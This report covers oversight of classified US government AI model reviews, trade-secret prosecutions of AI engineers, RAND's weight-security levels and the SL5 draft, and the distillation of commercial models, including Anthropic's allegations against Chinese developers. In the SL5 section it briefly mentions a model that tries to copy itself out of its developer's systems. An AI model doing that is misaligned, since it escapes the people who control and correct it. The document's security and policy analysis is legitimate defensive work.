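De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, a way to appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. These proposals seem the easiest to accept, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of reviews in a year.

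### The Moynihan Commission

Congress set up a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its unanimous report of March 1997 described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Secrecy limits what people may know rather than what they may do, and they often can't find out that it applies, whereas they can read an ordinary regulation. Except for nuclear information, which has its own statute, officials with classification authority decided what counted as a federal secret.

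Moynihan said officials created about 400,000 new secrets a year at the Top Secret level alone. By a 1994 estimate, the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified material at least 25 years old. The commission warned that so much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed and prevents the public from holding them to account.

The commission's best example was Venona, the codebreaking programme that exposed Klaus Fuchs. By 1950 the US government had proof of extensive Soviet spying, and the Soviet government knew this but the American public did not. Prosecutors in the spy trials of the period had to work without the best evidence, and for decades defenders of Julius Rosenberg could argue that the government had framed him. According to the commission, nobody told even President Truman about Venona, though historians disagree about how much he knew. The commission's work led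 the government to declassify the cables.

The commission accepted that the government should protect the details of weapons and of current operations, and argued that people would respect those secrets more if the government kept fewer others. Nobody has measured that effect, but the distinction between those secrets and others is useful. Live tasks in a cyber benchmark resemble weapon details, but a seven-page procedure that officials have already gone over with the companies it applies to does not, unless it contains technical material that nobody has described. The commission also recommended a general statute on what the government may keep secret, but Congress never passed one.

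### Congress

Congress has the broadest right to see classified work, but it gives that right mainly to a few committees. By law the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services and appropriations committees receive reports on the Pentagon's special access programmes, though the Defense Secretary may choose to brief only the committees' leaders on the most sensitive ones. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and few staff have both a clearance and the technical knowledge to judge a cyber benchmark.

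Committee members may learn that something is wrong and be unable to say so publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was untrue, but he could not correct it. Americans learned about the collection that June, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

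Executive Order 14409 makes congressional oversight harder in small ways. Hickok notes that it does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. It also relies on money Congress had already approved, so agencies could start the programme without explaining it in a new budget request.

The November 2026 elections may matter more than any of these rules. Democrats won majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so from January they will chair the committees and control their subpoenas. If the administration still refused to publish the framework, a committee could demand it and read it in a closed session. The administration could claim executive privilege, and the dispute might take months. Democrats had not settled which committee would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had declined to rule out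 a special panel, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one.

### Inspectors general and auditors

Inspectors general work inside government departments, where they investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking. The NSA's inspector general has cleared staff who could read the benchmark, interview the people who run it and check whether they treated two companies' models alike, something no outside critic can do. Inspectors general usually report to the head of the agency and to Congress, and their classified findings may never reach the public.

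The Defense Secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general into intelligence matters or sensitive operations if he decides national security requires it, though Congress must be notified. A president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

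The White House has no inspector general of its own. Companies sent customer lists to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, and officials drew the trusted partners from those lists. The NSA's inspector general could examine the benchmark but would have no clear authority over how the White House chose the partners. If the Commerce Department's testing centre does start reporting to a White House office, some of its work may also become harder to investigate.

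The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, usually when a committee asks. Some of its auditors hold clearances and regularly write classified reports. The order gives GAO no role, but GAO doesn't need one because its powers come from statute. It can sue an agency for records, except those about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A test of American companies' products does not obviously fit that description, so GAO would have a reasonable claim to see how the benchmark works.

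Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its members are senior officials who coordinate the administration's policy, so it adds no independent check on the NSA. In December it met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The auditors will examine the companies' safety controls, not the government's classified review.

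### Courts and information requests

A judge can review a classified programme only if someone sues and shows that the programme has harmed them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. A developer that does not know how the NSA scored its model might have the same difficulty. Anthropic was able to sue over its exclusion by the Pentagon partly because Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced it publicly.

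Even a valid case can fail under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of a military plane carrying secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The families obtained a declassified copy about half a century later. It described problems with the plane's maintenance and contained little about the equipment, but the families lost when they went back to court.

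The decision lets judges read disputed evidence in private but discourages them from insisting on doing so. If the government claimed the privilege over the benchmark, a developer might have to argue that its score was wrong without seeing the test. A judge might also dismiss the case if it could not proceed without the secret evidence.

Under FOIA a requester doesn't have to show any harm, and a judge can read the withheld pages and order their release, but judges usually defer to officials on what would endanger national security. As of early November no court appeared to have ruled on the government's reasons for withholding the framework. Protect Democracy's request failed, but it made the framework's title, date and length public because the government had to list what it was withholding.

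### Employees who report wrongdoing

Those who work on the review are the most likely to notice a faulty benchmark or a favoured company. They cannot lawfully take classified evidence to a newspaper, but the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence staff and contractors a route to Congress. An employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

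This route does not always work as written. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not pass it to the committees. They received it only in late September, after the dispute had become public. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

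The law's definition of an urgent concern includes serious deficiencies in an intelligence activity but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An NSA employee's report that an official had lowered a score to help a friend's company would clearly qualify. Many worries about AI safety, such as a warning that the threshold was too high to catch dangerous models, might not qualify, because a manager could call them disagreements about policy.

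Other rules prohibit agencies from punishing whistleblowers by revoking their security clearances, which they need to do their jobs. But it is hard to prove why someone lost a clearance, and courts generally won't second-guess the decision.

Staff at AI companies are in a weaker position. Suppose an engineer with a clearance helps her company prepare a model for the NSA and learns that officials have ignored a serious test result. If the company is taking part voluntarily and has no contract for the work, she may not count as a contractor under the whistleblower laws. She could still approach a congressional committee, but she would face a legal risk that an NSA employee with the same evidence would not.

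## AI staff who carry secrets, in US courts and under Chinese travel limits

An engineer who leaves an AI company still remembers what she learned there. Lutnick's June letter did not cover what Anthropic's foreign employees knew. Britain's bomb-makers had already shown how much former staff can reconstruct from memory. US law deals with the problem mostly after someone has left or been caught, through prosecutions, lawsuits and secrecy agreements. China has reportedly gone further by limiting where some of its AI researchers may travel.

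### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips train AI models efficiently, a job that gave him access to confidential documents about the company's data centres. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google logged such transfers, but this method helped him avoid detection at the time.

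The files described Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival could run stolen model weights, but to use these files it would first have to build the machines.

Ding was also working for other companies. In June 2022 the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. A document he circulated there said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

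According to the indictment, Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history and found the older uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was abroad.

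In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both offences involve taking a trade secret, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cited Ding's application to a Chinese state talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power.

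Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help China's government, or knew he would, when he copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to the talent programme in late 2023, months after most of the copying. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) notes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent or knowledge. An engineer who takes files first and looks for a sponsor later may therefore be guilty of theft but not of espionage.

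On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By comparison, an engineer who pleaded guilty to taking technology for detecting missile launches, and had transferred more than 3,600 files, received 46 months, the Justice Department announced. The defence had told Ding's jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), but the theft law does not require any of these.

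The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports, but the indictment alleged that Ding had transferred 7 per cent of his company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

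### The alleged recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has not been convicted.

Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. The complaint alleges that around 30 September OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room several times, though he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. According to the complaint, someone had also used a chatbot account associated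 with his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

Prosecutors later alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project and told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. They said he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers said he had a US citizenship interview on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The complaint itself does not allege spying. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports.

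A magistrate judge first held Alfozan as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a CNBC report, quotes a defence motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

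The charge suits a case with an unclear motive. Prosecutors must prove that Alfozan deliberately recorded, or tried to record, other people's private conversation. They don't have to show that the executives discussed a trade secret or that a foreign government was going to receive it, which is where the espionage counts against Ding failed. The maximum penalty is correspondingly low, at five years.

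A rule like the one in Lutnick's June letter would not have covered either man, because both were lawful permanent residents. Ding became one in 2021, the year before his first upload, and Alfozan in 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

### Copied files and remembered methods

Because Ding copied files, investigators could date his uploads, find the documents in his account and compare them with Google's originals. If he had instead read the same documents at work, copied nothing, and designed a similar system for Zhisuan from memory a year later, Google's logs would have shown only ordinary work. To win a lawsuit, Google would have had to show that the new design came from its secrets rather than from Ding's general skill, published research or his own new ideas.

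Remembering a trade secret instead of copying it is not in itself a defence. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled against insurance agents who had left with part of their former employer's client list memorised, holding that the law protects a trade secret whatever form it is taken in. But a court can compare the names on a client list, while an AI researcher may remember only that one approach to training failed and another looked promising. She can use this at a new company without writing down anything recognisable.

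The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal law for civil trade-secret cases, protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It lets competitors discover the same information independently or by taking apart a product they lawfully own. It does not protect the ordinary skill that an employee gains on the job. In AI research, that skill and the employer's secrets are often the same knowledge, which can be stated in a few sentences. For example, an experienced engineer's sense of how to mix training data may be the most valuable thing her employer owns.

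Companies therefore base their lawsuits on files and devices when they can. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and several former employees. According to Fortune, Apple alleges that one of them, an iPhone engineer named Chang Liu, kept a company laptop and continued to receive internal information from a friend at Apple. OpenAI told Fortune that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Apple could not have sued Liu merely for taking his years of experience to a competitor.

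Some courts have acted before any secret was disclosed. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, an employer argues that a former employee can't do her new job without drawing on its secrets, even if she means to be honest. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for its sports drinks, took a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of that job for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions about Gatorade while ignoring what he knew about PepsiCo's strategy.

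The argument describes well how AI researchers think. But it would also in effect bind employees to a non-compete agreement they never signed, so a California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 its law has declared them void even if the employee signed in another state. The federal act of 2016 defers to such rules. It also lets judges restrict someone's employment only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what that person knows.

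OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their head offices in California, so the most valuable methods in AI are in the state where the law does least to stop staff from taking them to a competitor. Companies elsewhere have more power to prevent this. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some departing staff in Britain to non-compete agreements of up to a year while still paying them. A year can be long enough to protect a training method, which may be public or out of date by then.

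Economists have long suspected that California's rule helped Silicon Valley. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that computer workers there changed employers more often than those in other computing centres. They found the same pattern in the rest of California's computer industry but not in the state's other industries, so the law is probably not the only cause. Job changes spread methods between companies, which helps the industry but hurts any project trying to keep a method secret.

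### Secrecy agreements for life

The US government can bind its own staff for longer. People with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless officials release them from it. Intelligence staff must also submit any writing on related subjects to their agency for prepublication review, even decades after they leave.

The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, who had worked for the CIA in Vietnam, published a critical book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. The Court still ruled against him, six to three, because he had broken his agreement. It gave the government all his profits from the book and required him to submit his future writing for review. In a similar case in 2020, a judge awarded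 the government more than $5 million that Edward Snowden had earned from his memoir and speeches. The judgment is hard to collect because Snowden lives in Russia.

A state-run AI project could ask its researchers for the same promise, and so could a company whose staff work with classified data. Such agreements avoid the constitutional difficulty of a law like the one Mark and Scher propose, because the researcher has consented. But they don't bind anyone who hasn't signed, including a researcher at another laboratory who works out the method independently.

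They also work much better for books than for advice given at a later job. Reviewers can strike a paragraph from a manuscript, but they don't attend a former employee's meetings at her next company, where she might advise a team against an experiment because she once saw it fail. If she saw it fail in classified work, her advice could be a crime, but to her new colleagues it would sound like an experienced engineer's opinion.

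The US government has occasionally restricted former staff more directly. The State Department revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, after he began exposing the agency's people abroad, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). People with security clearances must report most private foreign travel in advance. The government has not applied these powers to AI company staff in general, most of whom hold no clearance.

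### China's limits on travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were strongly advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States without an urgent reason, though they had not formally banned such trips. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information and that the United States might detain one as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at American request in 2018.

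Two weeks later The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported stricter treatment of staff at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 reasoning model had just surprised the industry. DeepSeek's parent company had reportedly collected some employees' passports to keep them from travelling abroad freely.

DeepSeek had already published R1's weights and a paper explaining the main method it used to train the model, so the travel limits could protect only the secrets the paper left out, such as failed experiments and plans for the next model. The limits also make it harder for a foreign company to hire DeepSeek's staff, which is a sensible aim if much of the value lies in tacit knowledge that people take with them when they leave. But holding employees' passports does not stop them from sharing what they know over a video call.

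Chinese officials acted more openly in the case of Manus, a company that makes an AI agent for research and office tasks. Its Chinese founders built the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

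In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called two founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they could not leave the country during the review. They could still travel within China. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, and Meta said the purchase complied with the law. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

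The order is an official decision, while the travel ban on the founders is known from press reports. Together they suggest that China does not accept that a company can take technology out of its reach by moving its office. The shares can be returned, but Meta had about four months to work with Manus's engineers, and no regulator can reverse what people learned in that time. Holding the founders probably did more to put pressure on the deal than to keep their knowledge in the country.

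### What tight control costs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories protect their secrets so poorly that they are in effect giving them to China. He wanted severe vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave. His argument depends on his estimate that the secrets will soon decide which country leads in a technology of great military importance. If that estimate is right, a project can accept losing many recruits over these restrictions.

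An AI project that admitted only cleared staff would start without a large part of the field. Non-citizens normally can't hold a clearance, and even citizens may wait many months for a Top Secret one. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens.

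There is also evidence that suspicion drives away people whom nobody has accused. The Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. It led to charges against a number of university scientists, and several of the cases collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, so worried people may be overrepresented. Many who think about leaving may never go, but the study also found that departures of Chinese-born scientists had risen. In Ding's case, a judge rejected the claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

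The most damaging example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 officials revoked his security clearance because they suspected he was a Communist. When he tried to return to China, they kept him in the US for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and led China's missile programme. He was still valuable after the delay because he could train and direct other engineers.

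Supporters of vetting can reply that these are examples of bad vetting. Good checks look at a person's conduct, debts and undisclosed ties rather than birthplace. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" for technology he allegedly stole. Google only needed to search for his name among the speakers at an investors' conference to notice this, without assuming anything about Chinese engineers in general.

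That reply is strong in Ding's case, but even careful checks produce false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, including four spies, and its vetting flags three of the spies and 2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 43 people, 40 of them innocent. The harm is tolerable if an alarm leads to a discreet inquiry, but if it leads to dismissal, the laboratory loses 40 innocent engineers who know its methods and have reason to resent it.

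There is little direct evidence about resentment in AI companies. The best comes from OpenAI, which until 2024 asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. The agreements silenced some people for a while but gave others a grievance to make public. When Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024, the company apologised and released former employees from the terms. The next month, current and former staff of several laboratories published an open letter demanding the right to warn the public about dangers.

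The Manhattan Project provides the clearest evidence that secrecy slows exchange inside a project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young soldiers at Los Alamos, running long calculations without knowing their purpose, finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. Feynman also reorganised the work, so knowing the purpose doesn't explain all of the ninefold gain. By Feynman's account, another Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, visited the Oak Ridge plant and found workers storing uranium without knowing how much of it could start a chain reaction, because the Army had withheld that information for security reasons. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to inspect the plant and explain the safety rules. Officials agreed to share the information only when Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for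 the plant's safety otherwise.

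## Stolen weights, distillation and independent replication

An AI project can lose its lead if outsiders steal its model's weights, train their own model on its answers, or work out the method for themselves. This can happen even if no employee leaves with a file or a remembered method.

### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later work on weight theft has largely adopted the report's terminology. RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the result of nearly everything a developer spends on training. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, but running such a model in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens (about 750 million words) for $5,000 or less.

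RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | A second check at login; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; a log of all sensitive actions |
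| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

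SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. The most capable states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful of targets. RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously, saying that a system at SL4 "can likely" stop its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It thought standard products and practices could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary changes, such as rethinking how companies build data centres, might take years.

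The experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND's conclusion about states therefore summarizes divided opinion, and nobody has tested it by experiment.

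RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in or a state's involvement. No government or company appears to have confirmed that a state has stolen a leading model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

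RAND's analysis mostly concerns a foreign state that wants to copy weights secretly. RAND warns that a company will find it significantly harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. RAND's security levels are therefore a poor measure of safety for a model in state custody if the danger is that the state itself will misuse the model.

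### Work towards the highest level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government specialists, published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They begin with the slowest tasks, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

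The design puts all research, training and internal use of the model on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in smaller "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only approved code can run. The hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, which should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail.

If outgoing data were limited to one megabit per second, copying out the 4-terabyte file of a model with 2 trillion parameters would take more than a year, but a one-page training recipe would still get through in a fraction of a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered very useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work.

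The limits would also restrict the developer, who would have to use encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also say current AI chips lack some of the protection they want, and they have not yet included defences designed for a model that tries to copy itself out.

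By August 2026 RAND was more optimistic about securing data centres that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) presents an SL5 design for them and says developers can build it today with proven technology. This is compatible with the 2024 conclusion, because these data centres need to allow far less access than those where researchers train and alter models. They would run fixed software and have limited connections and few visitors. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trials, and urges developers to start on detailed designs and prototypes.

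Security Level 3 (SL3) is a nearer target for most companies. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, and RAND thinks a company could introduce them in six to 12 months. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put both this standard and the SL5 draft on the programme of a July workshop on AI data centres. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, wants the government to move faster and proposes a national security effort in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

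These measures would protect a training method far less well than they protect weights. RAND left methods out of its 2024 report, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five separate levels of protection for them, based mainly on compartmentalisation. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict staff travel, remote work and communication, and move research into isolated buildings. The paper leaves each organisation to decide which methods justify these restrictions.

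### How a student model learns from a teacher

Even if a model's weights are well protected, customers can still use its answers to train another model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

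L = −Σ q(w) ln p(w),

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three continuations are possible.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% | 66% |
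| Sydney | 8% | 40% | 26% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% | 8% |

A model gives each word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. In this example, the training software changes each of the student's scores by the teacher's probability for that word minus the student's. It raises Canberra's score by 0.40 and lowers Sydney's by 0.32 and Melbourne's by 0.08. The loss falls from 0.74 to 0.53. Its minimum is about 0.38, when the student matches the teacher exactly. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, usually in much smaller steps and over millions of tokens.

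An outsider using a commercial model usually sees only the teacher's words, not its probabilities. The outsider then trains the student as if each word in the answer were correct, so the loss for "Canberra" is −ln p(Canberra), which falls from 0.69 to 0.41 in the step above. If the outsider asks 1,000 times and the teacher answers "Canberra" about 900 times, training on all the answers gives the student roughly the teacher's probabilities.

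The student model learns how the teacher model responds to the kinds of questions the developer asked. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and the developer doesn't learn how the teacher was trained. When the teacher's makers release a better model, the developer has to collect new answers or find its own way to improve the student.

### Anthropic's account of copying by Chinese companies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

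MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1 per cent. Anthropic says that all three sought Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades as rewards when training its own model, so it can benefit from another model without training its own to imitate that model's text.

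Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It was watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make it plausible that the companies were deliberately collecting training data, but outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

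CNN asked all three companies for comment, but Liu's report, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026), contains no reply from any of them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation to a US House committee. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Liu notes that DeepSeek had not publicly answered that claim either. OpenAI's public account was much less detailed than Anthropic's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

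In September, Anthropic further alleged that Moonshot had generated over 23 million exchanges between May and July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, but it is an automated summary of another outlet's story, so that figure needs a better source.

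Anthropic also alleged in September that Chinese companies had secretly passed customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If so, some of the exchanges were used to answer customers, though a developer could also have saved those answers for training. The total number of exchanges therefore doesn't show how many were used to train a model.

Even an exact count of training examples would not show how much ability a student model gained, but DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model gives some idea of what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model and tested both on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers to practice problems, scored 47.0 per cent. The version trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the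 larger R1 scored 72.6 per cent.

By that standard, 13 million exchanges could have improved MiniMax's model considerably, if most were good training examples. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number in its own experiment, though a smaller set can help if each example is well chosen. But in that experiment, DeepSeek could record the teacher's full reasoning. The student was also much smaller than the models these companies sell, and a stronger student has less to learn from the same answers.

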